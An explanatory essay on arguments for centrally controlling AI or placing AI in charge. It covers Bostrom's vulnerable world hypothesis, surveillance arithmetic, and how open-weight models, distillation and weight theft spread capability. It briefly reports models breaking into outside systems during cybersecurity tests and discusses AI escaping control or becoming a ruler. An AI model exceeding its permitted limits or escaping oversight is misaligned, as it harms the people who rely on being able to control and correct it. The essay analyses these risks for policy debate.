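# Safety Through Control: Why Some Would Rather See AI Centrally Controlled, or AI in Charge, Than Let It Spread

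## What does "safety through control" mean, and what is the argument for it?

Safety through control is the view that a dangerous technology is safest when one authority holds it or polices its use. Earlier campaigners applied this view to aircraft and atomic energy, and today it mainly concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The label covers a family of views, and few of the people who hold them use it for themselves. They disagree about whether the authority should be a government, a treaty body or a few licensed companies, and a small minority think it should be an AI.

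Opponents of safety through control believe powerful AI is safest when it is widely held. In *AI's manifesto war*, Axios reduced the rival proposals that technology executives published in July 2026 to one dispute over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Diffusion means this spread, whether by publication, sale, copying, theft or independent invention.

### The technology in dispute

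General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text or computer code. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time. Training a model produces a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Many leading companies therefore keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

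An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Such models greatly help researchers and firms with little money. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring them.

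Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator, so solving alignment would not by itself settle who should have the technology.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that helps with AI research yields better AI, which helps more. Researchers call a runaway version of this feedback an intelligence explosion. It could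 give one developer a decisive lead, and it would leave everyone else little time to respond.

### Three positions under one label

**Central control** means that human institutions decide who may build and use the most capable AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a fairly concrete version, a development project under US government control, with a board that must approve limits on the authority of the AI systems doing research there. The paper takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a milder form, a standards body for testing models before release.

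Under **AI-enforced control**, people set the rules, and AI systems handle surveillance and enforcement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a hypothetical extreme, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. Suspicious footage goes to a human officer, who decides whether to ask for an explanation or send the police.

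**Rule by AI** means that an AI system makes binding political decisions itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary version, the "AI Nanny", in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have worldwide surveillance and an army of robots, and block dangerous technologies. An AI-driven regime is a political order that rests on either AI-enforced control or rule by AI.

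Someone can accept central control without accepting the other two. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that China can buy, but he rejects government by AI. In a November 2026 post, he wrote that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*).

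The line between AI-enforced control and rule by AI is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Bostrom's officer is a real check only if he looks at the footage and sometimes disagrees with the algorithm. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence of "automation bias", the habit of trusting an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. An officer with that habit would let the algorithm decide whom to arrest, even if the law left that decision to him.

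### The argument in six steps

Supporters put the case in different ways, and most of them stop before the end. In full it runs:

1. Advanced AI lets small groups do catastrophic harm, or may itself escape human control.
2. It will spread unless someone stops it.
3. Among many holders, some will be malicious, careless or racing one another.
4. Defence, and punishment after the fact, will not keep up.
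5. So one authority must hold the technology or police its use.
6. Human authority is too slow, weak or corruptible to do this, so an AI must do the work.

The usual example for step 1 is biological weapons. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, start from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult hoped to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number many times. It is hard to tell how far this has happened. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, but Bengio and colleagues found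 it difficult to judge how much the physical obstacles still hold people back.

Escape is a different danger from misuse. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are evidence that models can get past the limits their makers set, but they fall well short of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Having fewer holders of AI reduces the danger of misuse more or less automatically. But an escape from just one holder could cause a disaster, so a single authority reduces that danger only if it is more careful than the competitors it replaces.

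Most of the support for step 2 comes from open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and are irreversible after release. A single release anywhere is enough to spread a model. But step 2 also depends on the condition "unless someone stops it", so the case for a monopoly works only if diffusion would continue without intervention and an authority could stop it. If nobody can stop diffusion, no authority can keep the technology to itself, and the most it can do is police how people use it. If diffusion would stall anyway, no authority is needed to stop it.

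Step 3 can hold even if the holders mean well. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes a model with biological capabilities to speed up medical progress. Every other team may think this is reckless, but the least cautious team decides for all of them. Competition also leads people to take risks they know are unwise. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers at the leading companies increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

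Ordinary law relies on deterrence, and step 4 is the claim that deterrence and repair will both fail. Bostrom argues that deterrence will fail because some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The certainty of arrest would not stop them. Repair fails when damage spreads faster than people can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of being detected and sequenced.

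Step 5 follows from the first four only if the authority will be less dangerous than the scattered holders it replaces, a premise supporters often leave unstated. With that premise, the argument supports central control. A person can accept the argument up to this point without concluding that an AI should govern anyone.

Only step 6 leads to an AI-driven regime, and which one depends on whether the complaint is that human authority is slow, weak or corrupt. If it is merely slow or weak, the remedy is to equip it better, which is AI-enforced control. That doesn't fix corruption, because an incorruptible machine inspector that answers to a corrupt minister just makes the minister stronger. Anyone who thinks the people at the top are the problem has to take the decisions away from them, which is rule by AI. Goertzel makes both complaints. He finds regulators too slow for the technology, and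 he regards the corrupting effect of power as a fact about human psychology that need not hold for other minds.

Step 6 is in tension with step 1, because it gives an advanced AI more power than any government has had, while step 1 includes the fear that advanced AI will escape control. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped could itself become the "hierarch", the ruler at the top of the international order. Anyone who wants an AI guardian therefore has to show that it would be safe when other advanced AIs would not.

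### Which step critics reject

Some critics deny the danger in step 1. In December 2025, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Warns 'Destruction of Humanity' as OpenAI Researcher Resigns* that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has questioned whether present-day language models can develop into the autonomous systems that others fear. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened the part of that objection that concerns autonomy. Rendall and colleagues cite other sceptics who doubt that change would come so fast, because even brilliant inventions must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before they change much. On this view, societies would have longer to adapt than talk of an intelligence explosion implies.

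Others reject step 2 because frontier AI is not widespread at present. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Next Web (2026), citing a United Nations scientific panel, reported that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. But these figures concern who can train a frontier model. Copying one costs far less, so models can spread widely even if training stays in two countries. In the summer of 2026, for example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download it.

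The disagreement over step 3 is mainly about racing, since hardly anyone disputes that some people are malicious or careless. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could create one. If they are right, restraint and cooperation between governments would remove part of the danger without putting a single authority in charge.

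Critics of step 4 trust in defence. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argues that open models give cybersecurity defenders more tools. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers or defenders could use such findings, depending on who gets them first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. Step 4 looks stronger for engineered disease than for hacking. These critics instead propose resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it without first preventing access.

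Critics of step 5 may accept everything before it but fear the central authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could put almost all global power in the hands of one country, company or even person, for instance because an automated army makes a coup easier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the related point that a ruler who automates the main functions of civilian government needs the cooperation of fewer people, and that diffusion could help preserve checks on power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defends broad access on similar grounds.

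A person can fear both concentrated control of AI and AI itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called control of the industry by a few companies the "number two problem" after the existential risks (Fortune, 2026). In what is probably the fairest statement of the central issue, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor diffusion as safe in itself, and makes the outcome depend on whether those with power are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions.

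Step 6 has the most opponents, including people who disagree on nearly everything else. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had all spoken against handing society over to AI. Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs from one that does a job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a technical objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of the self-improving AI it is supposed to hold off.

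### Two views that resemble it

Halting development is a separate proposal from central control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon among the signatories. The statement's supporters want nobody to build superintelligence for now, while a believer in central control would let developers build it if the authority approved them.

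A halt needs enforcement, which makes the two proposals more alike. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a powerful global government could make a ban on self-improving AI work, and that an agency with the necessary powers would in effect be a world government for containing AI. Even so, a halt does not require a ruler, human or artificial. Inspectors could shut down forbidden projects without owning a superintelligence, and they could answer to states that monitor one another under a treaty.

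The other view is that AI is humanity's rightful successor. Goertzel attributes it to the researcher Hugo de Garis, who calls it "Cosmist". On this view, if our artificial successors turn out more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more ethical than we are, we have no reason to regret our own disappearance. Cosmists may want AI in charge as much as any supporter of rule by AI, but not for the sake of safety, since they can accept human extinction. The two views can converge over time. Goertzel's Nanny, meant to protect people, would also be ordered to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

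## Why might cheap destructive power call for surveillance and world government?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the most detailed case for step 5 of the argument, that one authority must hold a dangerous technology or police its use. The paper is about technology in general and discusses AI only occasionally. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, since people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

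### Easy nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

In this alternative history, Szilard cannot keep the secret. He has to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, and each explanation spreads the idea further. If the government closes the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists will work out why, and scientists abroad will discover the idea for themselves. Governments would have to control glass and batteries, whereas in the real world they had a scarce material to guard. In the optimistic version, the public might support a ban once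 a few cities had been destroyed, but the police would need informers, raids on homes and constant monitoring to enforce it. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

### The hypothesis and four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually reach a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A 15% death toll is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

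The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order. It has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly oppose the act.
2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
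3. A large number of people and states have the usual range of human motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Easy nuclear weapons are a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The more damage one attack does, the less easy it has to be. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not survive, because only one such team has to succeed.

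In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do something terrible. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines were very hard to find, so neither superpower could expect to attack without retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and fear alone could have started the war. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a race to superintelligence might work this way, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes bigger risks.

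A Type-2b vulnerability involves very many actors who each do a little damage. An example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No driver or farmer could wreck that world alone, but each would have the usual reasons to keep emitting.

Type-0 covers accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Bostrom considers this accident extremely unlikely, but he points out that experts sometimes get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. A few years earlier, their colleagues had relied on calculations to conclude that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

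The difference between Type 1 and Type 2a matters a good deal for AI. Watching the population might help with misuse by small groups, which is a Type-1 problem, but a government that could see everything its citizens did could still race other countries, which is a Type-2a problem. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might help with racing indirectly, for instance by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would worsen conflict between states.

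### Why policing and global governance are the remedies left

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He finds the first two of limited use.

Halting technological development altogether would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, which he regards as unrealistic and, if it worked, a catastrophe in itself. He favours "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Researchers could, for instance, avoid developing lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. But this mostly delays the danger, and does not solve the problem if destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

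Changing motives looks no better for Type-1 dangers, because one remaining attacker may be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, and that one that lets an average person kill a million people is about as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, or a billion. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore vary by several orders of magnitude, and halving the number of would-be attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. Changing motives is more promising with states, because there are few of them. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first.

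More ordinary precautions have gaps too. Other people can rediscover a secret, and controls on materials fail if the materials are already widely available. That leaves policing for dangers from individuals and global governance for dangers from states. Some dangers require both. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the world could not accept even one state that declined to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy.

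Global governance here means enough power to prevent the worst disasters, and it need not include powers over schools and taxes. For the hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Bostrom's broader term for a world with a single highest decision-making agency is a "singleton", and that agency could even be an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways rapid AI progress could lead to world government. One country or coalition might become stronger than everyone else combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger institutions to manage the new technology and stop racing. Without rival states, such a government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

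### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates an extreme form of preventive policing with his "High-tech Panopticon", which combines wearable cameras, algorithms and human officers. He deliberately gives the wearable device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Everyone must wear it around the neck except in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system has some privacy protections, such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

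He calculates that if the cost of this system fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world economic output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He doesn't estimate the cost at present prices. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall by reducing ordinary crime. A cheaper version would put tags only on people the authorities had listed as a special concern.

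Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the panopticon after a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement can take decades, and the superpowers never got rid of their nuclear weapons even though both accepted that the danger was real. One possibility is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that someone eventually turns the key. Designers could reduce that risk by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, though he leaves open how well this would work in practice.

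### What Bostrom endorses, and whether critics misread him

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives us a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of this reason, he writes, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who puts that probability at 10% should give the reason about a tenth of the weight it would have if the hypothesis were certain. He does not judge whether these steps would be desirable all things considered.

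Some critics have nevertheless read Bostrom as advocating the panopticon. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends him against this reading in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry, who criticised Bostrom in 2023, misunderstood him, because the measures in Bostrom's paper become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. He presents his own proposals more as additions to the paper's policies than as criticisms of them.

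The critics' reading has some basis in the text. Bostrom published in a policy journal and opened with a list of policy implications, including that a general ability to cope with black balls of the easy-destruction kind would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also tells readers who could influence policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection. But these claims are conditional, and quoting them as a call to build the panopticon now is a mistake. It is fairer to complain that he develops the benefits at length and gives the dangers about a paragraph, on the grounds that they are already well known. A policymaker who read only the opening list would get a one-sided picture.

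### The arithmetic of many holders

A made-up example shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose one million people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. The expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one attack is about 9.5% in a single year and 99% over 50 years.

In general, if N people each have a yearly chance p of attempting an attack, and the authorities stop a share s of the attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack in t years is 1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^(Nt). With p fixed at one in ten million, this gives:

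| People with the means | Share of attempts stopped | Expected attacks per year | Chance of an attack within 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | none | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 million | 90% | 0.01 | 39% |
| 1 million | 99% | 0.001 | 5% |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.01 | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 0.001 | 5% |
| 10,000 | none | 0.001 | 5% |

Even a police force that stopped 90% of attempts, which would be very good by ordinary standards, would leave a 39% risk over 50 years. Stopping 99% would cut the risk to about 5%. But if the technology then spread to ten times as many people, the risk would return to 39%, and the police would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring it back to about 5%. So the argument for a panopticon depends both on many people having the technology and on near-perfect prevention. If few people have it, a panopticon is unnecessary, and one that misses some attempts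 gives only partial protection.

The last row shows that limiting access to 10,000 people also gets to 5%, without any policing. Bostrom's more modest suggestions also limit access. For example, he would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. AI companies that keep their weights secret and sell access do something similar. But once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can reduce the number of people who hold them, so only policing or defence remains.

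The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula without the term for prevention. To gauge roughly how many people might one day be able to misuse a genetic technique, he counted the people who had published scientific articles on such techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If a million people had the means to end civilisation, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk over ten years to 1%. Sotos called this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

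These models make strong assumptions, including that holders act independently and that every attack that isn't stopped succeeds. Real attackers often fail, and if nine in ten would fail anyway, the effect is the same as police stopping 90% of attacks. Nobody has measured the chance that a holder will attack. Sotos cites an earlier model that also used one in ten million, but that figure was an assumption too.

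The 99% risk over 50 years without prevention comes from treating a guessed yearly chance of one in ten million as a known number. Suppose instead that the true chance is equally likely to be two in ten million or practically zero. The average is still one in ten million, but the 50-year risk falls to about 50%, because in half of the cases there is almost no danger.

The system would also raise false alarms. If there were one real plotter every ten years among the same million holders, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 100,000 a year.

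### Is the danger real?

One objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. The table already allows for this, since its figures are based on only one person in a million making an attempt in any ten years. A stronger objection is that the people with the motive are mostly not the people with the ability. Someone who wants mass death for its own sake may find it hard to recruit competent helpers, keep a laboratory running and stay out of prison. But organised groups with the motive do exist, and both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. They failed for lack of means, so the objection depends on whether the means will become much easier to get.

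The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that destructive acts are getting easier. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more harm, as many people say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than one living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. Sandberg found nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle about equally lethal per dollar, and saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

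In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives reasons not to take much comfort from the past. Nuclear weapons would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know the physics, and even William Leahy, a senior American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The fact that no one has found an easy method of destruction by chance is also little reassurance, because people who understand a subject do not search at random. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry to start one, it could spread across the planet, since burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example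 shows how a world might be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

I think Hanson's evidence counts against a steady increase in danger but bears less on a sudden jump. But this is a difficulty for Bostrom too.

Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Bostrom's reason for surveillance and world government is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, but present evidence does little to show how likely that is.

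Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He argues that if Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance, somebody should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms.

### Is surveillance the right remedy?

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. States were responsible for the world wars, the Holocaust, and the purges and man-made famines under Stalin and Mao. Bostrom accepts part of this point, noting that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. One reply is that only states had the means to kill on that scale in the past, and the hypothesis is about what happens when others get them. Global governance is also supposed to restrain states,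 but it would not restrain the world authority itself, so the risk of tyranny has to be weighed against the benefits.

An authority with enough power to prevent a disaster may also fail to use it. Governments that promise to cut emissions still subsidise fossil fuels, and not because they lack surveillance powers. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the problem of a safe first strike "trivial", because the authority can forbid the strike. That is true if "effective" includes wanting to do the right thing, but ensuring that the authority wants this is much of the difficulty.

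Surveillance could even produce more attackers. Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. In the example above, a surveillance state that stopped 99% of attempts but made people ten times as likely to attack would leave the 50-year risk at 39%. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Ćirković relies on a novel and general studies of totalitarianism without estimating its size.

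His own remedies are deradicalisation and a map of possible technologies that would show where the black balls are before anyone draws them. He thinks Bostrom largely neglects such mapping, which is a little unfair because Bostrom discusses differential development. A good map would also help people who are looking for dangerous technologies. Nielsen similarly observes that early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

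Better defences are the most natural alternative to surveillance. Cheap vaccines, good masks and early detection of outbreaks could make an engineered disease survivable without anyone wearing a surveillance tag. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a technology with an adequate defence is not a black ball, because it doesn't make devastation extremely likely. This is true by definition, but it makes the claim that black balls require surveillance much less informative, because it leaves open whether any real technology will defeat every defence. Sotos gives some reasons for concern about biology. A defence has to be manufactured, distributed and used in time, possibly in billions of doses, and each new pathogen may need a different one. Even so, he concludes that the world should put more effort into defence, and he leaves open whether anything short of perfect surveillance could remove the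 danger entirely.

Nielsen would rather change the surveillance than reject it outright. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have had little outside oversight or competition, because that means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. He only sketches the idea and does not say how the guarantees would work.

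## Is the spread of powerful AI inevitable?

Step 2 of the argument for control is that AI will reach more and more people unless someone stops it. This matters because how much policing a dangerous technology needs depends on how many people have it. Nobody can now stop the spread of models whose weights are already public, but the spread of models that don't exist yet depends on chips, money and the decisions of a fairly small number of companies and governments.

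### How AI capability spreads

The fastest way for powerful AI to spread is open release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and then put the weights online. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and came close to the best American models in Moonshot's own comparisons. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model on many chips at once, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Competitors therefore got a finished model and substantial help with building their own.

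Published methods help AI spread even when the model weights aren't released. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their products on it.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, along with Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi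 Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation from Claude explains part of the model's quality but nothing close to all of it. Both explanations can be partly true, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much each contributed.

A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. In 2024 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. Staff who change jobs also take knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

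Finally, any given level of AI capability gets cheaper over time. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, in Business Standard, reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens (small units of text) in three years. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier, according to its page *Open-weight models*. A government that restricted a capability to a few rich companies this year might have to monitor a great many ordinary computers to keep it restricted a few years later.

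### How far behind are the open models?

The usual measure of diffusion is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this for each major open model by counting the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a combined index of tests and the release of the open model's weights. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

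How far open models lag depends on when one looks, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Open models have mostly stayed a few months behind for over two years, with no obvious trend towards catching up or falling further behind.

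Open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. In October 2026 Epoch combined the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score and found that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at cybersecurity more closely that summer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and on the long attack it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured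 gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. But the closed models in this comparison came out before two others, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI did not predict whether open models would match those jumps.

Test scores probably understate how far open models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The closed companies also have better models than the ones they sell. The newsletter Interconnects argues in its article *GLM-5.3* that American companies often spend months on testing and other preparation before a release, while Chinese companies use those months to keep improving their scores. The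 gap between unreleased models matters more in a race between governments, but the risk of misuse by small groups depends on when anyone can download a capable model.

Even then, most people could not run the largest models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. The makers of one popular program for running models recommend at least eight of Nvidia's top chips for K3, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's setup lists 64 or more. A small group would have to rent that hardware or buy access from a company that has it, which gives someone a chance to notice what the group is doing. This obstacle shrinks as costs fall.

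### What slows it down

Training a leading model takes money, scarce chips and people who have done it before. Secrecy also helps slow the spread, since a competitor that cannot see the weights or training methods has to work out more for itself.

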